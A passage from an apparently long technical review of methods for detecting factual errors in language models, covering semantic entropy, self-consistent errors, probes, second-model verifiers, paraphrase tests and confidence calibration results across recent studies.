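Suppose we ask a model ten times where Barack Obama was born. Six answers name Chicago, three name Honolulu and one names Boston. The semantic entropy is

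−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If all ten answers had different wordings and we counted wordings instead of meanings, we would get ln 10, or 2.30, which is the maximum for ten samples.

Now suppose all ten answers name Chicago. They form one group with a probability of 1, so the semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten named Honolulu.

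The grouping can also go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a LLaMA 2 model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in two groups and flagged a correct answer.

### The errors it was built to catch

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary and so change with the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (KRAS G12D). The term excludes systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model learned from false training text. Farquhar repeated the point in a University of Oxford statement (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes,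 this new method won't catch that."

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of six open chat models and five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and simple maths problems. Ordinary entropy, which counts different wordings separately, scored 0.69. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.70, and a probe on its final hidden state gave 0.69.

The test counted every wrong answer, including the consistent ones that the method can't catch. Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations must be a principal category of error, because the probe scored lower than the method even though it could in theory detect other kinds of error too. This argument depends on the quality of the probe, which was a logistic regression with 400 training questions per dataset. A better probe might have scored higher.

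### Errors that survive fifteen samples

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested detectors separately on the errors that a model repeats. They recorded a model's greedy answer to a question, then sampled 15 more answers. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples shared its meaning, and an inconsistent error if any sample differed in meaning.

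The result depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the samples are. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its own probabilities. At 0.5, the setting Tan and colleagues used, it in effect squares each token's probability and rescales the results, which favours the most likely token. Suppose a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.7 and "Honolulu" 0.2, and spreads the remaining 0.1 thinly over many other cities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Chicago" rises to about 0.92, and the model will answer "Chicago" 15 times in a row about 31% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% at a temperature of 1.

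An error can therefore count as self-consistent even when the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports that in nine Qwen and Llama models, 16 to 47% of wrong answers occurred when the right answer had at least that probability at the point where the model settled on its answer.

Raising the temperature makes models repeat their wrong answers less often but hardly helps to detect them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, took 1,000 wrong answers to which two small chat models had given an average token probability of at least 0.95, and sampled each question ten more times. At a temperature of 0.5, Mistral repeated the same wrong answer 83% of the time and Qwen 87%. At 1.0, the rates fell to 44% and 50%. But the AUROC of a score based on agreement between samples rose only from 0.53 to 0.55 for Mistral and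 from 0.51 to 0.53 for Qwen, presumably because the right answers became less consistent too.

Tan and colleagues ran their main test on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using questions from SciQ (school science) and TriviaQA. For each model and question set, they built two balanced datasets. One combined self-consistent errors with right answers. The other combined inconsistent errors with right answers, in the same numbers, so a probe had equal amounts of training data for both kinds of error.

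These are the average AUROCs over the eight combinations of model and question set, with the lowest and highest in brackets. "Self-evaluation" means asking the model whether its answer is true and taking the probability it gives to "true".

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 (0.82–0.92) | 0.46 (0.36–0.54) |
| Answer probability | 0.75 (0.65–0.86) | 0.56 (0.46–0.63) |
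| Self-evaluation | 0.79 (0.67–0.85) | 0.66 (0.53–0.75) |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) | 0.75 (0.69–0.79) |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.91 (0.86–0.96) | 0.81 (0.75–0.86) |

### Which of these failures the definition guarantees

Semantic entropy had to fail on self-consistent errors. A method that measures disagreement can't detect an error on which all the samples agree. If every such error has an entropy of exactly zero, the AUROC is half the share of right answers that also have zero entropy, because ties count as half. The lowest score, 0.36, would then mean that the model repeated about 73% of its right answers every time, and that the other 27% looked more suspicious than any of the errors. (Two of the eight scores are slightly above 0.5, which exact zeros would rule out. Tan and colleagues computed the entropy from ten samples instead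 of 15, so they may have drawn new samples, a few of which disagreed.)

The low score for answer probability also results partly from the repetition itself, because a model that expresses the same meaning 15 times in a row must give that meaning a high probability. However, the score also depends on how predictable the wording is.

The average AUROC fell by 0.12 for self-evaluation and by 0.10 to 0.14 for the probes. The definition doesn't guarantee these drops, since a model could repeat "Chicago" every time and still give "true" a low probability when asked about it. The paper's real discovery is that methods that don't use repeated sampling also tend to miss the errors that repeated sampling misses.

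The size of this effect is uncertain because Tan and colleagues don't mention limiting the right answers to those the model also repeated every time. If they didn't, some right answers were inconsistent while every error was consistent, which would lower the score of any detector that treats confidence as a sign of truth. But a probe trained on this data could learn that inconsistent answers are more likely to be right, and score above 0.5 without detecting truth. Comparing self-consistent errors only with equally consistent right answers would have been fairer.

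Even so, 0.81 is well above the 0.63 to 0.69 that Cheang and colleagues' best probes achieved on associated hallucinations. The two kinds of error only partly overlap, and the probes also differed, since Tan and colleagues used a small neural network and chose the best layer for each model. Their questions also covered many topics, so a probe could score higher by learning which topics a model tends to get wrong. The drop from 0.81 to 0.75 on an unfamiliar question set suggests that the probes learned some such patterns.

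Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found a similar problem when they changed the prompt instead of resampling. They gave 16 models multiple-choice questions in several versions, for example with the options reordered. They called an answer consistent if two random versions led to the same choice at least 80% of the time. Entropy differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers on all three of their main question sets, but between right and wrong answers on only one.

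They conclude that such methods detect consistency, not correctness. Their evidence is limited because they compared only each model's average scores, and they acknowledge that the detectors could do better on individual answers. They also show why results vary so much between benchmarks. Most errors on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, stayed the same when the prompt changed, while errors on Med-HALT, a set of medical exam questions, were much more random.

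### The effect of size and further training

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in five Qwen models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four Llama models, with 1 to 70 billion. The larger models made fewer errors, almost entirely because inconsistent errors fell sharply with size. Self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly.

This could make a detector look worse as the model improves. Suppose a small model makes 400 inconsistent errors and 100 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 100 of each. Given the averages in the table, the AUROC of semantic entropy over all errors would be about 0.80 for the small model and 0.67 for the larger one, even though the larger model makes 300 fewer errors.

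A steady number of self-consistent errors doesn't mean that the same errors persist. The larger model may have corrected some and begun repeating wrong answers to questions on which the smaller model's answers varied. Farquhar and colleagues also saw no such decline, since the AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled at a temperature of 1, which would have made fewer errors self-consistent.

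Estimates of how common these errors are depend on such choices. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters produced ten identical outputs for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. The paper proposes training the model to give more varied answers when it is uncertain, which can help only if the model has some uncertainty about the answers it repeats.

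The training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant probably makes confident errors more common. Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their chat versions on 22,267 factual questions. The chat versions made 10 to 35 times as many errors with an average token probability of at least 0.95. In a series of checkpoints built on Llama 3.1, the number of such errors rose at every stage:

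| Stage of training | Confident errors | Confident right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training on text | 0.28% | 6.5% |
| Imitating example answers | 1.16% | 13.3% |
| Learning from preferences between answers | 2.79% | 21.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 3.83% | 24.6% |

(The figures are percentages of all questions.) This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that training which rewards only right answers favours a model that commits to its best guess. But confident right answers became more common too. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, the share that was wrong rose from about 4% to 13%. This threefold increase is serious, but much smaller than the nearly fourteenfold rise in the number of errors.

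Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in chat models. The 0.51 is hard to believe if it covers all errors, because Farquhar and colleagues got 0.79 with chat models and, by Huang and colleagues' own count, only about 11% of the Mistral chat model's errors were this confident. It may cover only confident errors, in which case that selection largely explains the low value. Their tables are also inconsistent. In one, chat training lowers Mistral's overall accuracy from 52% to 42%, while in another it raises accuracy on both sets of questions. The direction of the main result seems plausible, but the exact figures are unreliable.

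### Asking a second model

If a model's own activations are of little use for detecting an error, another model's might be more useful. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

They therefore gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model, called the verifier, and trained a probe on the verifier's activations. The final score combines the two probes:

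score = (1 − λ) × s₁ + λ × s₂

Here s₁ comes from the model that wrote the answer and s₂ from the verifier. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, was chosen by testing it on separate questions. On self-consistent errors, the average AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.86 when the probes were trained on the same question set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they were trained on the other set.

In these tests the verifier was always larger than the model it checked, so some of the gain may have come from the larger model's greater knowledge. Tan and colleagues also tried four verifiers on Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors in SciQ. Qwen2.5-7B's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825.

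| Verifier | λ | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best weight was 1, which means ignoring the original model's activations. Anyone who can run the larger model might do better to ask it the question directly. Each small verifier did slightly worse alone than the original model's own probe, but adding it still improved the score by 0.01 to 0.02, so a different model seems to contribute a little independent evidence.

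Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, calculate the perplexity of one model's answer using a second model's probabilities, without training a probe. The score is high when the second model would be unlikely to give that answer. In their example, Llama answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen gives "1942" a low probability.

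This works well on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where the average AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. The verifier didn't have to be more capable than the first model. On trivia questions without supporting documents, the choice of verifier mattered a great deal, because a verifier that lacks a fact will also assign the right answer a low probability. For the answers of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, entropy had an AUROC of 0.84. Using a larger Llama model as the verifier gave 0.94, while using Qwen-7B, which answered fewer of the questions correctly than the larger Llama, gave 0.74.

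### When the second model shares the mistake

The 9.6% overlap probably makes errors look more independent than they are. An error counted as shared only if Llama gave the same wrong answer as Qwen in every sample. Llama was also five times the size of Qwen, so it could probably answer many of the questions correctly.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on another, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate this agreement, because there are few wrong options and one is often the most tempting. Still, agreement was higher between models from the same company, and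 between more accurate models even from different companies. This is a drawback when using one model to check another, because accurate models are otherwise the best verifiers.

Models are most likely to share errors that come from training data they have in common. The link between Obama and Chicago appears in text that every large developer is likely to use, so a second model may well make the same mistake. A surname rule like the one in Wang and colleagues' experiment could also mislead several models.

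Missing data may have a similar effect. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code in which models referred to software components that don't exist. Of the invented items involving modules, 55% were produced by more than one model, compared with 25% of the other invented items. The suggested reason is that incomplete coverage of modules in the training data confuses different models in similar ways.

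Newer models from competing companies also share errors. *The Future of Facts* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on verifying factual statements, and on every dataset the two models agreed on wrong verdicts more often than chance would predict.

A second model should therefore help most with mistakes that only the first one makes. Tan and colleagues don't report how well their combined probe did on the errors that both models made, which would be its hardest test.

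### Confidence and correctness in 2026 models

The models Tan and colleagues tested are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Outsiders can't use probes on most of the leading models, but they can ask a model how confident it is, sample its answers repeatedly or see when it declines to answer. The results vary widely between models and tasks.

Some of the clearest overconfidence is in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on 87 open problems in geometric analysis. On average, it estimated its chance of resolving a problem at 62%, but it resolved only 10% of them. Estimating the difficulty of research is quite different from recalling a birthplace, so this result provides little evidence about hallucinated facts.

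On an easier task, reading values from charts, two models stated about the same confidence but differed in accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports an average stated confidence of about 98% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 89%.

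ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models for an answer and a probability on 200 multiple-choice questions. They scored the results with the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stating 90% costs 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Guessing among four options and honestly stating 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875.

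Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, at 0.367, and five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones from the same generation. This is consistent with Tan and colleagues' finding about size, because the Brier score also improves when a model gets more questions right. Only a quarter of the questions tested recall of text, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a *Harry Potter* book.

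Repeated sampling can be misleading in large commercial models too. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, answered a difficult science question 50 times. In 77% of the runs, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those runs. GPT-4.1's samples agreed more often than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but its answers were no more accurate. An exploratory test found similar overconfidence in newer Claude models.

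When GPT-4.1 mini worked through the questions step by step, the error rate among its high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%. Many of these errors may therefore be failures of reasoning, which could be less common when a question only requires recalling a fact.

For factual recall, the closest evidence comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark that doesn't penalise a model for declining to answer. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of its responses were wrong and the remaining 9% were partial answers or refusals. When it didn't give a right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models did so only 4% of the time.

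Some current models can thus avoid most wrong answers by declining, at least when a benchmark gives them no reason to guess. But we can't tell from a low rate of wrong answers how easy the remaining ones are to detect, and the benchmark's published scores don't measure how many of them a model would repeat if asked again. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5's confidence on SimpleQA rises with how often the entities in a question and its answer occur together, so the remaining wrong answers could include many like "Chicago".

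## Questions a model can answer, asked in different words

Repeating a question can only catch errors that change from one sample to the next. Changing the wording can catch others, because a model may answer a plain question the same way every time but differently when a sentence or two comes before it. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) collected errors of this kind and measured how confident the models were in them. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025) extended the work to more prompts and checked whether the models could really answer the questions.

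### How six answers decide what a model knows

Both papers use short questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The prompt contains three solved examples, and the model answers each question six times, once by greedy decoding and five times by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. If all six answers match the answer key exactly, Simhi and colleagues count the fact as known. If none does, they count it as unknown. They set aside the remaining 3 to 5% of questions.

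The main models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, all small open models from 2024. Each could answer about two thirds of the questions in TriviaQA and about a third of those in Natural Questions.

Both labels can be wrong. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 favours the most likely answer, so a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and one wrong answer 0.2 will get all six right about two times in three. For some "known" facts, the model therefore also gives a wrong answer substantial probability, and a small change in the prompt might be enough to make that answer the most likely one. A model that fails all six times may still have encoded the fact, since Calderon and colleagues found that models often can't recall facts they have encoded.

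### Harmless text that changes the answer

Next, the researchers asked the known questions again with extra text in front. Some prompts are requests for accurate answers. Others are written in the voice of a hesitant speaker who wants help with difficult questions. The "Alice-Bob" prompt contains deliberate spelling mistakes and describes a weaker student named Bob who only needs to pass a test. The "realistic" prompts resemble requests and instructions that people actually write, and human annotators rated them as neutral.

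In one example, Llama had consistently answered "polar bear" when asked for the national animal of Greenland. When the prompt began with a request for truthful and meticulously accurate responses, it answered "Arctic fox".

Between 3.7% and 6.4% of the known TriviaQA answers became wrong, depending on the model and the prompt. For Natural Questions the range was 7.1% to 13.9%. The content of the added text made little difference to these rates. For Gemma on TriviaQA, 4.0% of known answers became wrong with the request for accuracy and 4.2% with the misspelled story about Bob.

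Some of the errors may come from having fewer solved examples rather than from the added text, because the altered prompts all contained one example and the test of knowledge had used three. But the text seems to affect which questions a model gets wrong, because any two types of prompt shared only 29 to 47% of their combined errors in the same model.

### Checking the labels with steering

Simhi and colleagues used steering to test whether the models really had the knowledge. Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it answers. The researchers averaged the activations for right answers (F) and for wrong ones (H), then pushed the model from the second average towards the first:

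E′ = E + α(F − H)

Here E is the original activation and α sets the strength of the push. They applied it at the 48 attention heads that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

The vector is an average over hundreds of questions, so it carries almost no information about Greenland. If steering changed the answer from "Arctic fox" back to "polar bear", the right answer would have to come from the model itself. Steering should therefore correct only errors about facts the model knows.

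On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13 to 21% of the errors about known facts and 5 to 7% of the errors about unknown facts. The gap appeared in all three models and with every type of prompt, so the two groups differ. But steering failed on about four in five of the errors about known facts, so it can't be used to sort individual errors. It also shouldn't have corrected any errors about truly unknown facts, which suggests that the "unknown" group contains some known ones.

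The gap may also reflect how close the right answer was to being the model's top choice. An answer the model has just given six times in a row is probably still a close second after the prompt changes, so a small perturbation can make it the top choice again. An answer it never gave is probably much less likely. Yu and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why noise corrected extraction errors more easily than enrichment errors.

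### Errors made with high certainty

Both papers measured models' certainty in their wrong answers about known facts in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the difference in probability between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that minimized the total number of wrong answers classed as certain and right answers classed as uncertain.

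Suppose three wrong answers have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and three right ones have 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. A threshold of 0.45 misclassifies only the wrong answer at 0.9, and no other threshold does better. That answer would count as a certain error because it is wrong but its probability is above the threshold.

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, 10 to 40% of the errors were on the certain side. In *HACK*, which calls such errors "certainty misalignment", the range was 9 to 43%. As a share of all known questions, these errors are much rarer. For Mistral, about 5% of known TriviaQA answers broke under the realistic prompts, and about 18% of those errors were certain by the probability measure, or roughly 0.9% of known questions. On Natural Questions the figures were 9% and 40%, or roughly 3.6%. (The percentages come from slightly different sets of prompts, so the products are approximate.)

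"Certain" is also relative here. Simhi and colleagues give six examples of certain errors, one from each model. The three from chat models have probabilities between 0.89 and 0.99, but the three from base models have only 0.31, 0.42 and 0.49.

Two of the six aren't errors. A chat version of Gemma answered "Molly Parker" when asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. Parker played her in the 2018 series, but the answer key lists June Lockhart, from the 1960s original. The base version answered "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of different species in an area. That is the correct term, but the answer key lists "biodiversity".

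The researchers had tried to remove such cases with automatic rules, which discarded 10 to 45% of the apparent errors. The rules checked for synonyms and near matches, among other things, but they can't detect a second correct answer that shares no words with the first.

Faults of this kind would be most common among the errors the model was certain of, because a model should be confident when it is right. If the model was certain of 20% of its apparent errors, and 5% of all the apparent errors were really right answers that it was certain of, those right answers would make up a quarter of the errors it was certain of.

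Simhi and colleagues also argue that the certain errors are a distinct type, because the same questions produced them under different prompts. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the sets of certain errors under two prompts had a Jaccard index of 0.28, compared with 0.05 for randomly chosen errors. But the least certain errors recurred nearly as often, with an index of 0.23. A simpler explanation is that a model's confidence depends mostly on the question, so it changes little when the prompt does. This explanation fits the base models better than the chat models. For the chat version of Mistral, the indices were 0.36 for the most certain errors and 0.14 for the least certain.

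### The CM-Score

A filter can catch most errors and still miss nearly all the certain ones. Simhi and colleagues propose the CM-Score to measure this:

CM-Score = (certain errors that the method catches) / (all certain errors)

In the strict version, an error counts as certain only if all three measures agree, while in the flexible version one is enough. Suppose a model makes 200 errors, 40 of them certain, and a filter catches 150 errors, including only 10 of the certain ones. It catches 75% of the errors, but its CM-Score is 0.25. A filter that rejected every answer would score 1, so the score is useful only alongside the share of right answers the filter keeps, which the researchers also report.

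They compared three kinds of method on Natural Questions. Prompts that told the model to reflect on its answer, or that referred it to examples that weren't there, had the lowest CM-Scores. Methods that reject uncertain answers did somewhat better, but still far worse than they do on errors in general. These methods were bound to do badly here because the researchers had selected the errors for high certainty. Semantic entropy was bound to do badly on Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors for the same reason.

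The third kind of method, a linear probe on the activations of layer 15, did almost as well on the certain errors as on the rest. When the researchers trained it on a mixture that was 65% certain errors, it beat the existing methods by a further 1 to 5 percentage points.

The probe performed steadily, whereas Cheang and colleagues found that probes did much worse on associated hallucinations than on unassociated ones, possibly because the two studies chose different errors. A model that answers "Arctic fox" has recently answered "polar bear" six times, so its activations may still contain traces of a competing answer, while a model that answers "Chicago" may have no other strong candidate.

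Comparing answers across prompts would also make these errors easy to catch. In each case, the model had answered the plain question correctly six times, so the two answers disagree even if the model was certain of the wrong one. But the disagreement would cast doubt on the right answer too, so the usefulness of the comparison depends on how often right answers change between prompts.

### One question in several wordings

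*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 13 models on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two sets of maths problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question and checked that they still asked the same thing. The researchers kept only paraphrases that shared less than 80% of their words with the original and that a second model judged to imply the original and be implied by it. The models answered with deterministic decoding, so any change in their answers came from the wording.

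Rewording changed the grades on some questions but hardly changed average accuracy. The researchers graded each factual answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They define the mismatch rate as the share of questions on which the grade for the original wording differs from the most common grade across the wordings. The highest rate in the main results was just over 23%, for the smallest Qwen3 model on maths. Qwen3-1.7B's rate on TruthfulQA was slightly lower, at 23%, but its accuracy was 16.9% by either grade because it gained as many correct answers as it lost.

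The table shows the percentage of questions that a model answered correctly, along with its mismatch rate.

| | Every wording | Original wording | At least one wording | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 25.0 | 38.3 | 49.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, SimpleQA | 1.6 | 4.2 | 8.7 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 58.5 | 76.3 | 85.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 65.2 | 75.5 | 13.7 |
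| Llama-3-8B, TruthfulQA | 13.1 | 28.8 | 51.0 | 17.2 |

Faghih and colleagues conclude that models often have knowledge they can't retrieve reliably. When GPT-4.1 failed on the original wording of a TruthfulQA question, it got at least one paraphrase right 45% of the time. On SimpleQA, which asks about more obscure facts, the figure was 20%, and for Qwen3-32B it was 5%. Rewording seems to help less when a model has little relevant knowledge.

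The figures for "every wording" and "at least one wording" probably exaggerate the gap, because a single bad paraphrase can affect either figure. People who checked the SimpleQA paraphrases agreed with the automatic check 96.9% of the time. If the other 3.1% asked something different, a set of eight paraphrases would contain at least one bad paraphrase about 22% of the time. The mismatch rate is less sensitive to bad paraphrases because it uses the most common grade.

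The researchers also had models write their own paraphrases before answering. On a subset of SimpleQA, this raised the share of right answers for six of seven models, but some models also gave many more wrong answers because they declined less often. For Qwen3-8B, right answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, while wrong answers rose from 48% to 76%. For GPT-4.1, right answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, and wrong answers stayed at about 50%.

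Faghih and colleagues used ordinary paraphrases, without looking for ones that would cause errors. *Hallucination-R1* (September 2026) tests the worst case by training a model to find paraphrases that turn correct answers into wrong ones. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of doing this, a search through 50 would succeed for 92% of correct answers. A detector that searched this hard for a change would therefore flag nearly every answer, including most of the correct ones.

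### Right answers under pressure from false ones

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested prompts that contain false claims about the subject, unlike the prompts so far. They chose 995 questions that the open model Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples. Before each question, they placed a conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same plausible but wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

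A model that gives consistent answers on its own may therefore still change its answer when others disagree. But the fall in accuracy doesn't show that the model lacked the knowledge, because it may have deferred to the group. The size of the fall depends on the set-up. In later tests with the same model, six agents giving wrong answers reduced accuracy to 62% on one group of questions and 81% on another. Adding one agent that gave the right answer raised accuracy noticeably in both groups.

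The two groups differed in how well the model answered related questions. Xu and colleagues measure this with a neighbour-consistency score:

score = p(target) × [p(n₁) × p(n₂) × … × p(nₘ)]^(1/m)

Here p(target) is the share of samples in which the model answers the main question correctly, and p(n₁) to p(nₘ) are the shares for m related questions. The second factor is a geometric mean, which falls sharply if the model does badly on even one of them. For example, if a model always answers the main question correctly and its shares for four related questions are 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.1, its overall score is 0.55. The ordinary average of those four shares is 0.75.

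For one main question, the researchers asked the model which queen founded the Queen's Medical Center in Hawaii with King Kamehameha IV. The model always correctly answered "Queen Emma", but it said no when asked whether Emma is remembered as the founder of a hospital in Hawaii. The researchers then put an accurate but unrelated exchange before the main question, confirming that Queen Victoria reigned over the United Kingdom, and the model changed its answer to "Queen Victoria".

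Each main question had about eight neighbours on average. The researchers ranked the questions that each model had always answered correctly, then compared the top and bottom 35%. These are the percentage falls in accuracy when other agents supplied wrong answers or misleading facts.

| | Low neighbour consistency | High neighbour consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8 | 17.6 |
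| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 22.6 | 11.3 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 28.3 | 18.7 |

The score therefore helps to predict which right answers a model will keep giving. It may do so partly by measuring familiarity, since the high-scoring questions were also easier and about better-known subjects. Asking a model to reconsider its answer reduced the fall, which for Qwen3-30B went from 28.8% to 16.0% in the low-scoring group.

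The score can't detect hallucinations as it stands, because computing it requires knowing the right answers to the main question and all its neighbours. Xu and colleagues also tested it only on questions the models had answered correctly, so their results don't show whether wrong answers have lower scores.

We could instead build the neighbours from the model's own answer, but this would probably fail on errors like "Chicago". A model that gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace can still correctly answer that Chicago is in Illinois and that Obama lived and worked there. The strong association behind the error would make the neighbouring answers more consistent.

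Training can make right answers more stable. Xu and colleagues taught a model 100 new facts, then trained it to give the same answers with or without distracting text. Its accuracy under pressure then averaged 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two standard training methods. But the procedure doesn't depend on the facts being true. It would presumably make false answers more stable too, and a detector that looks for changes in answers would then be more likely to miss them.

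### What a change detector would flag

Suppose a detector asks each question again in different words and flags the original answer if the new one disagrees. When a question has only one right answer, a disagreement proves that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but not which one. The model correctly answers "polar bear" when asked plainly about Greenland, but wrongly answers "Arctic fox" when the prompt also asks for accuracy. If the user asks plainly and the detector adds the request for accuracy, the detector will raise a false alarm. If the user includes that request and the detector asks plainly, it will catch an error.

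Simhi and colleagues' results suggest that if the detector checked well-known answers with one altered prompt, it would wrongly flag about 4 to 14% of them. Using more prompts would raise this rate, because different prompts cause errors on different questions. If two prompts each caused errors on 10% of the questions the model knew, and 38% of the questions affected by either prompt were affected by both, together they would cause errors on about 14.5%. With Xu and colleagues' agents, which all give the same wrong answer, the rate would be about 66%, even though the model had given the right answer 30 times in a row.

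A fuller estimate is possible with Faghih and colleagues' data, which show how often the grade changed for right answers and for all others. The estimates in the table are for a detector that flags an answer if any rewording of the question changes the grade.

| | Right answers flagged | Other answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 34% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, SimpleQA | 44% | 23% |
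| Qwen3-32B, SimpleQA | 63% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 23% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, TruthfulQA | 30% | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B, TruthfulQA | 32% | 41% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning, TruthfulQA | 14% | 50% |

(The paper's main table gives lower overall rates of change than these figures imply, so they are approximate.)

The detector is of little use on SimpleQA. Out of 1,000 questions, GPT-4.1 would answer 383 correctly, and the detector would flag 130 of those answers along with 260 of the other 617. About 67% of the flagged answers would not be correct, compared with 59% of the unflagged ones. For GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, correct answers changed grade more often than the others.

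The detector works better on TruthfulQA. About 43% of GPT-4.1's flagged answers would not be right, compared with 16% of the unflagged ones. Reasoning helps considerably with Qwen3-32B, mainly because its right answers become much more stable.

The difference between the two sets of questions makes sense if a right answer is stable only when the model has learned it well. Qwen3-32B answered 4% of SimpleQA correctly, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, which change easily. High confidence in an unstable right answer may be unjustified, but flagging the answer still removes a right answer.

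The column for other answers is not a true detection rate. It includes refusals, which aren't hallucinations, and it misses changes from one wrong answer to another, because both get the same grade. A method that compared the answers themselves would detect a change from "Chicago" to "Boston".

The maths results suggest that weaker models often switch from one wrong answer to another when a question is reworded. Llama-3-8B's answers to two wordings of a MATH-500 problem received different grades 11% of the time, but the numbers themselves differed 45% of the time. All of the additional changes were between wrong answers, so on factual questions a real detector would probably catch more errors than the table suggests, with about the same number of false alarms.

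We can reduce false alarms by flagging an answer only when its grade differs from the most common grade. For GPT-4.1, the published rates imply that this rule would flag 11% of right answers and 16% of the others on SimpleQA, and 6% of right answers and 20% of the others on TruthfulQA. Even on TruthfulQA, where the rule works better, it would miss about four in five of the answers that weren't right.

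Replacing the original answer with the most common result doesn't help either. It would change GPT-4.1's accuracy from 38.3% to 38.4% on SimpleQA and from 76.3% to 75.1% on TruthfulQA.

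## Adding noise inside the model

Instead of rewording a question, researchers can disturb the network while it processes the question. Three detectors from 2025 and 2026 take roughly this approach, but their assumptions seem to conflict. Two treat a right answer as more stable than a wrong one, and the third treats it as less stable.

### Ten slightly different models

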